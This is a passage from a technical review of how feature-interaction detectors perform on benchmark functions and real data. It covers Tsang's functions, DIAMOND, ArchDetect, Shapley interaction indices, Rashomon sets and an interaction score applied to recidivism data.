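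The rule depends on how the formula is written and ignores the range of the features. Tsang and colleagues drew the features from $-1$ to $1$ in every function except F1. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) kept the formulas and labels but drew the features from 0 to 1. This removes the interaction between $x_6$ and $x_7$ in F5, because $|x_6+x_7|$ equals $x_6+x_7$ when neither feature is negative. On the original range the pair interacts strongly, with a discrete derivative of $2-0-0+2=4$ from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$.

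The same thing happens in F7, which contains $\max(x_3x_4+x_6,\,0)$. With features between 0 and 1, $x_3x_4+x_6$ is never negative, so the maximum has no effect and $x_3$ and $x_6$ don't interact. A detector that correctly scores either pair zero loses credit for it. In another test by Gao and Sun, the H-statistic with its refitting procedure found 88% of F5's labelled pairs on average, or seven out of eight. That is the highest score a method can get on F5 without reporting an interaction that doesn't exist.

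The range also determines which definition of interaction does well. With features between $-1$ and $1$, the term $x_8x_9x_{10}$ averages to zero over $x_{10}$. Its three pairs have no pure interaction, so the energy should miss them, while a full or Shapley score should detect them. With features between 0 and 1, averaging leaves $x_8x_9/2$, and the pure interaction of $x_8$ and $x_9$ accounts for three quarters of the combined variance of all the terms that contain both. The range from 0 to 1 therefore favors pure scores much more, although the formula and the labels are identical.

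Some of the other labelled interactions are real but tiny. Gao and Sun measured the strength of all 104 pairs in the functions themselves, with features between 0 and 1. They divided the square root of each pair's interaction energy by the function's standard deviation. This ratio was below 2% for 40 pairs. Two of these are the pairs that do not interact at all, and the other 38 come from splitting higher-order terms into pairs.

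F7 has the term

$$-\frac{1}{1+(x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8)^2},$$

which accounts for ten of the function's 14 labelled pairs. The product of five numbers between 0 and 1 is usually small, and its square is smaller still, about 0.004 on average. The whole term has a standard deviation of less than 0.02. F7 also contains the sum of all ten features, whose standard deviation is 0.91. Missing these ten pairs would have almost no effect on a description of F7, but it would cut a detector's recall on the function by 71 percentage points.

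Whether a missed pair matters depends on the purpose of the search. A biologist looking for any departure from additivity would want the weak pairs, while an insurer would not add them to a tariff. The 2% cutoff also depends on one definition of interaction, the pure interaction, so a pair that interacts strongly but only through a third feature could fall below it.

### Tests with one kind of interaction

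Janizek and colleagues avoided higher-order terms when they tested Integrated Hessians. They used five independent features with a standard normal distribution and made every pair interact. In the first dataset the outcome is

$$10x_1x_2-9x_1x_3+8x_1x_4-\dots-x_4x_5.$$

The second dataset has similar coefficients, but replaces each product with the larger or the smaller of the two features. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on each dataset until it explained more than 99% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the true interactions and each detector's scores, both for the whole model and for single cases:

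| Detector | Products, whole model | Products, single cases | Larger or smaller, whole model | Larger or smaller, single cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

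Contextual decomposition splits the signals inside a network into a part that comes from chosen features and a part that comes from the rest. NID does not produce scores for single cases.

The whole-model test is easy for scores based on the predictions. All the pairs in a dataset interact in the same way and differ only in their coefficients, so any score that increases with the size of the coefficient ranks them correctly. Three detectors with different definitions scored 1.000 on both datasets, but we can't tell from their agreement how they would rank pairs with different kinds of interaction.

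The Hessian scored 0.008 on single cases, and even a perfectly computed Hessian would do no better. It measures a rate of change, while the true value in this test is the term's contribution to the prediction. For the term $10x_1x_2$, the mixed derivative is 10 in every case, but the contribution is positive when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The expected rank correlation between the coefficients and these contributions is exactly zero.

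The labels may also explain the low scores for single cases in the second dataset. If the true value was the whole term, such as 10 times the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, it included main effects. For two independent standard normal features, main effects account for about 85% of the variance of the larger value, so the whole term has a correlation of only about 0.4 with its interaction part. This would explain why even the Shapley interaction index, which Janizek and colleagues computed exhaustively, reached only 0.271 on a network that fitted the data almost perfectly.

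They also tested detectors by measuring a network's error rather than by comparing scores with labels directly. The outcome was a sum of 20 pairwise terms in ten features. For each case, they multiplied the term for the detector's highest-ranked pair by random noise, retrained the network and measured the error, then did the same for each following pair. A good detector should make the error rise quickly. Integrated Hessians and a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did best on all five kinds of term they tried. However, one kind was $\tanh(x_1+x_2)$, which has large main effects, and the noise destroys those along with the interaction. The test therefore favours detectors that find large terms, whether or not most of the term is interaction.

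### Functions that suit one detector

The largest gaps between detectors come from Tsang and colleagues, who tested ArchDetect, the detection part of Archipelago, in *How does this interaction affect me?* They used 40 features, each equal to 1 in the case to explain and $-1$ in the baseline. The first of their four functions adds up products of two features. The others contain AND terms, which equal 1 if every feature in a list has its required value and $-1$ otherwise:

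- The second function has one AND term that requires features 1 to 20 to be 1, and another that requires features 11 to 30 to be 1.
- The third requires features 1 to 20 to be $-1$ in one term, and features 11 to 30 to be 1 in the other.
- The fourth has a short term that requires $x_1=x_2=1$ and $x_3=-1$, and a long one that requires features 11 to 30 to be 1.

All four functions also include a main effect for every feature. The AUCs were as follows, where 0.5 is the result of guessing:

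| Detector | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

ArchDetect computes the discrete derivative for a pair in two contexts, one with all the other features at 1 and one with all of them at $-1$. If the pair belongs to a long AND term that requires 20 features to equal 1, the first context meets the other 18 conditions. The term then depends only on the pair, and its discrete derivative is $1+1+1-1=2$. In the second context, the same is true of the term in the third function that requires values of $-1$. In the fourth function, each pair in the short term has a nonzero derivative in one context or the other.

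A method that learns from randomly drawn cases has almost no chance of finding the long terms. If each feature is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, all 20 conditions hold in about one case in a million. A dataset of 10,000 rows would have a 1% chance of containing such a case, and without one, ANOVA and NID can't detect the interaction.

The two Shapley indices need a different explanation, because their definitions do cover these interactions. Meeting all 20 conditions raises an AND term by 2, from $-1$ to 1. For a term that requires 20 features to be 1, the exact Shapley interaction index gives each pair one nineteenth of that increase, or 0.105, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 0.0105. Pairs that share no term get exactly zero, so either index would have an AUC of 1.0 on the second function if computed exactly. The same is true for the third and fourth functions if pairs are ranked by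 absolute value. The low scores must therefore come from errors in estimating the indices. Computing them exactly by brute force would require the values of $2^{40}$ feature sets, about a trillion.

The fourth function has 193 interacting pairs, three of which come from its short term. A detector that ranks those three first and orders the rest at random has an expected AUC of $(3+190\times0.5)/193=0.51$, which matches the score of both Shapley indices.

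Tsang and colleagues state that the functions suit ArchDetect's two contexts and that the other methods were not designed for them. Li and colleagues' interaction score also reaches 1.0 on all four functions when it uses the same contexts.

A function that defeats ArchDetect is just as easy to write. One example is an AND term that requires $x_1=x_2=x_3=1$ and $x_4=x_5=x_6=-1$. For any pair we test, at least one of the other four features has the wrong value in each context, so the term stays at $-1$ and ArchDetect gives all 15 pairs a score of zero. The exact Shapley interaction index would find all 15, because it is 0.1 for pairs with the same required value and about $-0.07$ for the others. This term is also much easier to learn from data, since its conditions hold in one random case out of 64. Tsang and colleagues exclude such functions by assumption.

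In the same paper, Tsang and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and compared scores for phrases with people's ratings of those phrases. For the highest and lowest tenth of scores, the correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago's attribution method, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and $-0.02$ for the Shapley interaction index. Integrated Gradients, which scores words one at a time and measures no interactions, reached 0.74. People rated how positive or negative each phrase was, which corresponds to its joint effect. The low correlations therefore show that interaction scores are bad measures of a phrase's sentiment, but they are weak evidence of how well the methods detect interactions.

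### Choosing a list of pairs

A ranking can be accurate without showing where the real interactions end. Chen and colleagues address this with DIAMOND, which trains a model on the original features together with artificial copies called knockoffs. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the outcome, so pairs that include a knockoff show how high a score can get by chance. DIAMOND uses these scores to choose a cutoff meant to keep the expected share of false pairs in the list below a target.

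Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on F1 to F10 with 30 features, 20,000 rows and a 20% target for the share of false pairs. It met the target with every type of model they tried, including a transformer. When they used existing interaction scores without first removing main effects, the share of false pairs exceeded the target.

Gao and Sun repeated the test with several other methods, including their own, which keeps a pair only if a second model trained on separate data reproduces its interaction. iLOCO-Split measures how much worse the predictions become after retraining without one or both features. FAST adds pairs to an additive model as long as its predictions improve. Gao and Sun also generated data from an additive function with 50 features, which has no interactions, so every reported pair is false.

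| Method | Labelled pairs found, F1 to F10 | False pairs in the list, F1 to F10 | Runs that report a pair in additive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| replication test | 62% | 0% | 10% |
| DIAMOND | 31% | 7% | 90% |
| H-statistic with refitting | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| iLOCO-Split | 60% | 67% | 45% |
| FAST | 90% | 51% | 30% |

All the methods in the table except FAST used XGBoost.

DIAMOND met its target on F1 to F10, as Chen and colleagues had reported, but it returned interactions in 90% of the runs on additive data, which have none. Tests on F1 to F10 cannot reveal this problem because each function contains interactions. In 96% of DIAMOND's false pairs, both features had main effects. The fitted model had represented a little of the curvature in those effects as an interaction, and the knockoffs could not produce a similar one because they have no main effects.

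Much of the replication test's low share on F1 to F10 comes from labelled pairs that interact only weakly. Among the 64 pairs with a strength above 2%, the test found 91% with XGBoost and all of them with a neural network, while DIAMOND found 45% to 47%. This cutoff favours the replication test because the test excludes interactions below 2% of the spread of the predictions, but the gap remains with a cutoff of 1%, where the replication test found 76% to 81% and DIAMOND 38%.

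### Interactions in the function and in the model

All these labels describe the function that generated the data, but a detector examines the model. Gao and Sun use a function containing the interaction $x_0x_1$ to show how the two can differ. They added two irrelevant features, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are noisy copies of $x_0$ and $x_1$ with a correlation of 0.9. A model can represent part of the interaction with the copies instead of the originals.

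In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost and 50 features, the replication test returned the true pair and two pairs that include a copy of a feature. The labels mark those two pairs as false, but the XGBoost models contained both interactions at about a seventh of the strength of the true one, and models trained on separate data reproduced them. An auditor would want to know about these interactions, but they would mislead a scientist studying the process behind the data.

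For neural networks trained on the same function, the same test returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The two kinds of model had learned different interactions.

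## How much interactions can change at little cost in accuracy

XGBoost and the neural networks could learn different interactions from the same function because such differences often reduce accuracy very little. For squared loss, a short derivation gives the exact increase in error.

### The cost of changing an interaction

Let $f^*(\mathbf{x})$ be the average outcome among all cases with features $\mathbf{x}$. No model has a lower expected squared loss. If a model predicts $f^*+h$ instead, its expected loss is

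$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*-h)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)h]+\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

The middle term is zero because $Y-f^*$ averages zero among cases with the same features, and $h$ is the same for all of them. The excess loss is therefore $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, the mean squared difference between the model and $f^*$. A Rashomon set around $f^*$ contains every function in the model class for which this difference is at most $\epsilon$.

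With independent features, the terms of the functional decomposition are uncorrelated, so removing a pair's term raises the loss by exactly its interaction energy, and adding a term raises it by the new term's energy. A tolerance of $\epsilon$ therefore allows a model to drop or add any interaction with energy up to $\epsilon$. More generally, if a pair has strength $s$ (the square root of its energy) in $f^*$, its strength among models within this tolerance ranges from $\max(0, s-\sqrt\epsilon)$ to $s+\sqrt\epsilon$.

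Two pairs can also trade places in the ranking. Suppose their strengths are $a$ and $b$, with $a>b$. Lowering the first by $u$ and raising the second by $v$ costs $u^2+v^2$, and the pairs tie when $u+v=a-b$. The cheapest way to reach a tie is to split the change equally, which costs $(a-b)^2/2$. The order can therefore reverse whenever

$$a-b<\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

For example, suppose the outcome has variance 1 and an analyst treats models as equally good if their $R^2$, the share of variance they explain, is within 0.01 of the best. Two interactions that explain 4% and 1% of the variance have strengths of 0.2 and 0.1. These differ by 0.1, which is less than $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.14$, so their order is reversed in some model in the set. A model that uses the whole tolerance can move the strengths to about 0.13 and 0.17. The 1% interaction can also disappear, while the 4% interaction always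 has a strength of at least 0.1. Any pair that explains more than about 0.34% of the variance can overtake the 4% pair.

The tolerance also allows many weak interactions. Gao and Sun ignore those below 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. In this example, an interaction at that limit has an energy of at most 0.0004, so a model could contain at least 25 spurious ones and stay within the tolerance of 0.01.

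Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, name noise in the outcome as one cause of large Rashomon sets. Noise does not appear in $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, so it doesn't change which functions lie within a fixed tolerance of $f^*$, but it makes small differences in loss harder to measure. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the measured gap between $f^*$ and $f^*+h$ on $n$ test cases has a standard error of about $2\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]/n}$. For the gap to exceed two standard errors, $n$ must be larger than about $16\sigma^2/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. If noise makes up half of the outcome's variance, this requires about 800 test cases for a gap of 0.01 in $R^2$ and 80,000 for 0.0001. This fits Rudin's remark that the Rashomon effect may be smaller in problems without noise.

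### How correlation lowers the cost

Suppose that $f^*=x_1x_2$, all features are standard normal, and $x_3$ has correlation $\rho$ with $x_1$, while $x_2$ is independent of both. The best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_3$ is $\rho x_3$, so a model could use $\rho x_3x_2$ instead of $x_1x_2$. The two terms differ by $x_2(x_1-\rho x_3)$, which has mean square $1-\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, moving the whole interaction from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_3,x_2)$ therefore raises the mean squared error by 0.19, which is 19% of the variance of $x_1x_2$.

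Sharing the interaction between the two pairs adds less error. The model $x_2(x_1+x_3)/2$ gives both pairs the same strength and adds an error of $(1-\rho)/2$, which is 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.5 with independent features. In Gao and Sun's XGBoost models, the pairs that included a noisy copy had about a seventh of the true pair's strength. Giving one such pair that much strength in the present example adds an error of as little as 0.3% of the interaction's variance, so fitting for accuracy does little to prevent it.

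A stricter cutoff does not solve this problem. When Gao and Sun raised their minimum strength from 2% to 10% of the spread of the predictions, the XGBoost lists lost nearly all their false pairs, but also 84% of the true interactions in F1 to F10 that were stronger than 2%.

Correlation between the two interacting features has an even larger effect, because main effects can then replace the interaction. The reason is visible in the identity

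$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The first part is additive, and the second is small when the features are nearly equal. To find the best additive substitute when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation $\rho$, let each feature's curve be $c(x^2-1)$. The error must average zero at every value of $x_1$. For normal features, $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2\mid x_1]=\rho x_1^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_2^2-1\mid x_1]=\rho^2(x_1^2-1)$, so the condition is $c+c\rho^2=\rho$. The best additive function is therefore

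$$\rho+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2+x_2^2-2).$$

The product has variance $1+\rho^2$, of which this function explains $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$. The cost is the rest:

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the change increases the mean squared error by about 0.02, compared with a variance of 1.81. The interaction energy, which averages over the features as if they were independent, falls from 1 to 0. If the features were independent, the same change would increase the error by 1.

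The table gives each loss in accuracy as a share of the variance of $x_1x_2$. The correlation is between $x_1$ and its copy $x_3$ in the middle columns, and between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the last column.

| Correlation | Equal strength for the true pair and the copy's pair | Whole interaction moved to the copy's pair | Interaction replaced by main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
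| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |

Interaction can be defined so that its size matches the accuracy lost by leaving it out. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes a decomposition in which each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For two features, the interaction is then what remains after the best additive fit, so its variance here is 0.02 rather than 1. The additive fit becomes the main effects, so they contain squares even though the formula $x_1x_2$ has none. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) also finds second-order terms in the main effects of its example, which has correlated normal features.

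*On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (Matuschek and Kliegl, 2015) shows the same problem in survey data on 7,748 children. The models predict how many years of education a child expects to complete from the mother's and father's education, which have a correlation of 0.67. In a model with straight-line main effects and a product term, the product's coefficient is 0.017, as if having two well-educated parents had an extra benefit. Adding the square of each feature changes the coefficient to $-0.012$. Both estimates are statistically significant, and $R^2$ rises from 0.197 to 0.208. When Matuschek and Kliegl allowed main effects of any smooth shape, the interaction vanished.

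They conclude that data alone cannot resolve the ambiguity, and that researchers need experiments in which they control the features. This is too strong if every combination of feature values can occur, because the additive substitute is then less accurate and a large enough sample would reveal the difference. But it is a fair warning about samples of ordinary size and analyses that assume straight lines. *Interacting With Curves* reports that under realistic conditions such analyses can find an interaction 100% of the time when there is none.

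### Four models with the same accuracy

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, constructed a dataset on which four different models have the same $R^2$, 0.729. They call the models a Rashomon quartet. The outcome is

$$y=\sin\left(\frac{3x_1+x_2}{5}\right)+\text{noise}.$$

A third feature, $x_3$, does not appear in the formula, but all three features have pairwise correlations of 0.9. The linear model only adds its features, and the decision tree uses only $x_1$, so neither can contain an interaction. The generating function is not additive, because it applies a sine to the sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

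The other two models, a random forest and a neural network, can contain interactions. Biecek and colleagues plotted only the partial-dependence curves of single features, so the quartet doesn't show how much interaction these two models learned. In these curves, the prediction rises with $x_3$ in the random forest but both rises and falls with it in the network.

The formula for excess loss helps explain the tie. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the generating function has an energy of about 0.002, or 0.4% of the outcome's variance. Predicting with the function itself would give an expected $R^2$ of about 0.76. All four models fall short of this by roughly 0.03, which is several times the loss from removing the interaction. Even $x_2$ is hardly needed, because it is correlated with $x_1$ and the best smooth curve in $x_1$ alone would reach about 0.75. Most of the accuracy that the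 linear model and the tree lose comes from approximating a smooth curve with a straight line or a few steps, and very little comes from lacking an interaction.

Biecek and colleagues deliberately created this tie. They tried a few dozen settings of the function and then about a thousand random seeds for the training data. The quartet therefore shows that such ties can exist, but not how common they are.

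Close ties also occur on real data that nobody adjusted to produce them. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, Rudin and colleagues compare an additive model, which has no interactions, with a seven-leaf decision tree, which does. The additive model predicts 72.3% of loan outcomes correctly and the tree about 72%. They write that the trees rely only on interactions, but this overstates the contrast, because splitting on a feature usually gives it a main effect as well.

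### The two roots of a quadratic equation

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim with their opening example. They describe the two formulas for the roots of $ax^2+bx+c=0$ as error-free models:

$$f_1=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a},\qquad f_2=\frac{-b-\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}.$$

Two models with zero squared error on the same target can differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, because both match the target on all the others. The two formulas give different answers for $x^2-3x+2=0$, 2 and 1, so at most one of them can have zero error when each equation has a single target.

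If the task accepts either root, the loss could be the square of $a\hat y^2+b\hat y+c$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction. No single predictor is then best, and equally accurate models can differ greatly even when their features are independent. Some practical problems have this form. For example, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. But the tasks that Li and colleagues go on to study, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, have one recorded outcome per case.

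In their own experiment with the quadratic, they drew 12,000 sets of coefficients uniformly between 0 and 1 and trained one neural network to predict both roots, so the two formulas are outputs of the same model rather than competing models. This setup matches neither version of the task. About three quarters of such equations have complex roots. For those with real roots, using one formula to predict the other's root gives an infinite expected squared error, because the roots differ by $\sqrt{b^2-4ac}/a$ and $a$ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

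The network also made errors, with a mean squared error of 0.33. Li and colleagues then varied it slightly and found versions that ranked the pairs of coefficients in a different order from the exact formula. This supports their general point that approximate models can contain the wrong interactions, and it doesn't depend on the claim about two perfect models.

The same limit applies to their other example, a linear model and a neural network that performs just as well. If the features are independent and the linear model is the best possible predictor, no interaction in the network can be stronger than the square root of the network's excess loss. The network can therefore contain interactions that the linear model lacks, but only weak ones.

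### Claims about a model and claims about the data

Li and colleagues conclude that interactions extracted from a single model may not be trustworthy, and that analysts should study a whole set of accurate models. They argue that an accurate model may not preserve the true interactions, and that other accurate models may contain different ones. Both are good reasons to doubt a claim about the data, but not a claim about the model itself.

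Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because its model penalizes high debt much more for applicants with a short credit history. An equally accurate model might not have this interaction and might have approved the loan. This may be an argument for changing the model, but an explanation of the bank's decision still has to describe the model the bank used.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction for Shapley values of single features. They recommend marginal filling-in to explain a particular model and conditional filling-in to learn about the process that produced the data. Langbein and colleagues apply the same labels to the two versions of the functional decomposition.

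To test the first recommendation, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on a lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value and replaced the top features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change in log-odds from replacing that feature with its average. The experiment illustrates what marginal values measure, but it is weak evidence that applicants could use them to get a loan.

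For the second recommendation, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they spread credit across each group. Marginal values also recovered more of the genes when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what the conditional values required took six hours.

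Another reason conditional scores suit claims about the data is that models with nearly the same predictions on realistic cases get nearly the same conditional scores. If two models differ by $h$, their average predictions given any set of features differ by the conditional average of $h$, whose mean square is never larger than $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. For $x_1x_2$ and its additive substitute at a correlation of 0.9, the mean squared conditional interactions are 1.19 and 1.17. The mean squared marginal interaction is well above 1 for the product but 0 for the additive model.

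The score is almost the same for both models, so we can't use it to tell which of them contains an interaction. Most of the 1.17 comes from the overlap between the features, which also gives the additive model $x_1+x_2$ a nonzero conditional score. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that such overlap can even cancel a real interaction.

Neither filling-in rule removes the ambiguity about interactions in the data, and researchers still disagree about which one to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes because the conditional one treats association as causation. It also cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal one can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

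A single model can still support a claim about the data if its interaction is strong enough. If the features are independent and a model's excess loss is at most $\delta$, a pair with strength $s$ in that model has a strength of at least $s-\sqrt\delta$ in the best predictor $f^*$. For example, if the strength is 0.3 and the excess loss is at most 0.01, the pair's strength in $f^*$ is at least 0.2. However, analysts rarely know the excess loss, because they can measure a model's total error but not how much of it is unavoidable noise. A more accurate model would show that the error can be reduced, but such a model may exist even if nobody has found it.

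Retraining the same kind of model on new data doesn't confirm an interaction either, because both models can shift part of it to the same noisy copy. A replicated interaction is thus a finding about the training procedure. Gao and Sun suggest, but have not tested, that confirming interactions with a different kind of model would probably remove many of the false pairs in their correlated example, but would also drop true interactions that only one kind of model represents.

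The distinction between model and training procedure also matters for deployed systems, because companies retrain their models. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a study in which D'Amour and his colleagues trained several copies of image classifiers, language models and medical systems. Most copies differed only in their random initial weights. Their accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test data, but they varied much more, sometimes ten times as much, on tests of particular behaviours, such as how well they handled pixelated images. An audit of one copy's interactions is valid for that copy, and the auditor would have to repeat it after retraining.

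D'Amour compares the Rashomon effect to a problem in causal inference, where several explanations can fit the same observations. Averaging contradictory explanations rarely gives the right one, so he doubts that averaging over models solves the problem. He recommends defining the quantity of interest more precisely, using knowledge of the subject and collecting better data. Biologists face this problem with single genes. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites evidence that different types of cancer classifiers reach similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes. An experiment that varies two genes independently would remove the correlation that makes it easy to replace one model's interaction with another's.

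Defining the quantity to be estimated can also change how an existing analysis is judged. Simonsohn objects that unmodelled curves bias estimates of how one variable changes another's effect. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) argues that this objection fails once researchers state which causal effect they want to estimate and under what assumptions.

Having many good models to choose from can help someone who has not yet picked one. Rudin and colleagues recommend searching the Rashomon set for a model that is easy to check or meets other requirements, such as fairness. An insurer who finds an additive model within the tolerance can use it and have no interactions to explain, though customers' claims may still depend on interactions that the tariff leaves out.

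## Experiments that sample equally accurate models

The cost formulas require the best predictor $f^*$, which is unknown for real data. To measure how much interactions vary across accurate models, researchers therefore have to collect such models and score the interactions in each one. Li and colleagues did this, while most other researchers who study Rashomon sets score only single features.

### The feature interaction score and its cloud

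Li and colleagues measure an interaction by how much worse a model predicts when it loses information. They replace one feature's values with independent draws, in practice by shuffling the column, and record the increase in loss, $\varphi_i$. They then replace two features at once and record $\varphi_{ij}$. The feature interaction score (FIS) is

$$\mathrm{FIS}_{ij}=\varphi_{ij}-\varphi_i-\varphi_j.$$

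They call $\varphi_i$ a main effect, but it also includes every interaction that involves the feature, because replacing the feature disrupts those too.

Computing the score for each model in a Rashomon set gives a cloud of scores for the pair, which Li and colleagues summarise by its lowest and highest values. Nobody can list all accurate neural networks, so they start from one trained network, the reference, and create variants by multiplying each input by a constant. They call these constants masks. A mask of 1.1 on age, for example, makes the network treat a 40-year-old as a 44-year-old. The search works as follows:

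1. Set every mask to 1, which leaves the reference unchanged.
2. Raise one feature's mask in small steps while the loss stays within the tolerance $\epsilon$ of the reference. When a step goes too far, cut the step size to a tenth and continue, up to a fixed number of cuts.
3. Lower the mask from 1 in the same way, and repeat for every feature.
4. Combine the masks of two features so that their separate loss increases add up to a chosen total, at most $\epsilon$, and compute the FIS of the resulting model.

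The search is fast because it runs once per feature instead of once per pair. However, two masks that each stay within the tolerance can exceed it together. Suppose the reference model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ predicts perfectly and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting either mask to 1.158 raises the squared loss by 0.05, but setting both raises it by 0.17 rather than 0.1. Li and colleagues show this gap in a "halo plot", which compares the joint increase with the sum of the separate ones. Unless the search also checks the combined model's loss, the reported range can include models outside the Rashomon set.

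### What the score measures

With squared loss, independent features and a model equal to $f^*$, replacing $x_i$ raises the loss by twice the total variance of the terms that contain $x_i$. The factor of two arises because the original values and the replacements each contribute that variance once. Replacing both features raises the loss by twice the variance of the terms that contain either one. A term that contains both counts once in the joint increase but twice in the sum of the separate increases, so

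$$\mathrm{FIS}_{ij}=-2\sum_{S\supseteq\{i,j\}}\mathrm{Var}(f_S).$$

This is $-2$ times Hooker's superset measure, so FIS counts full interactions and gives stronger interactions more negative scores. For $x_1x_2$ with variances of 1, the two separate increases and the joint increase are each 2, so the score is $2 - (2 + 2) = -2$.

If the model differs from $f^*$, the same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{FIS}_{ij}=-2\sum_{S\supseteq\{i,j\}}\mathbb{E}[f^*_S f_S].$$

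A term in the model therefore affects the score only to the extent that it matches a term in $f^*$. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ but a model has learned $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$. Replacing either feature raises the loss by 2 and replacing both raises it by 4, so the score is 0 despite the spurious interaction. This is a serious limitation for studying Rashomon sets, because their models may differ mainly in their spurious interactions.

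Correlation causes the opposite error. Let $y=x_1+x_2$, with variances of 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the model be exactly right. Replacing one feature raises the loss by $\mathbb{E}[(x_1-x_1')^2]=2$. Replacing both with separate independent draws $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ raises it by

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{Var}(x_1'+x_2')=(2+2\rho)+2=4+2\rho.$$

The score is therefore $2\rho$, although the model is additive. If the analyst shuffles the two columns together, which preserves their correlation, the score is $4\rho$.

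Positive correlation raises the score and interaction lowers it, so the two effects can cancel. For normal features and a perfect model of $x_1+x_2+cx_1x_2$, the score is $2\rho-2c^2(1+\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the score is zero if $c$ is about 0.63.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* gives a similar example for scores based on explained variance. In $x_1+x_2+\sqrt6\,x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, each feature alone explains half of the variance, as in $x_1+x_2$ with independent features. The remedy, which FIS lacks, is to fit the best additive model first and measure the variance it leaves unexplained. In the example, the unexplained variance is 2.7 out of a total of 10.5, and the overlap between the main effects contributes $-2.7$, which cancels it.

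The choice of loss can also produce a nonzero score when features are neither correlated nor interacting. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with root mean squared error. For $y=x_1+x_2$ with independent features and a perfect model, replacing one feature raises this error from 0 to $\sqrt2$, and replacing both raises it to 2. The score is therefore $2-2\sqrt2$, or about $-0.83$.

To connect FIS with ArchDetect, they simplify the loss further, to the average of $y-f(\mathbf{x})$. When FIS compares one case with one baseline, as in the benchmark where both methods scored perfectly, this loss makes it equal to ArchDetect's discrete derivative, up to sign. But shuffling an independent feature across a dataset does not change the average prediction, so every pair would score zero with this loss.

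### Recidivism in Broward County

The main experiment uses data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features: age, race, prior crimes, gender, juvenile crime and current charge. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reoffending, set $\epsilon$ to 0.05, and sampled the Rashomon set in three ways. Besides the greedy mask search, they used adversarial weight perturbation, which changes a network's weights in directions that increase its loss, and retraining from new random starting weights. The table gives the FIS ranges for four of the 15 pairs, in thousandths:

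| Pair | Greedy mask search | Weight perturbation | New random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, race | −0.89 to 2.07 | −0.26 to 0.11 | −0.008 to 0.006 |
| race, prior crimes | −1.51 to 6.73 | −0.29 to 0.23 | −0.012 to 0.018 |
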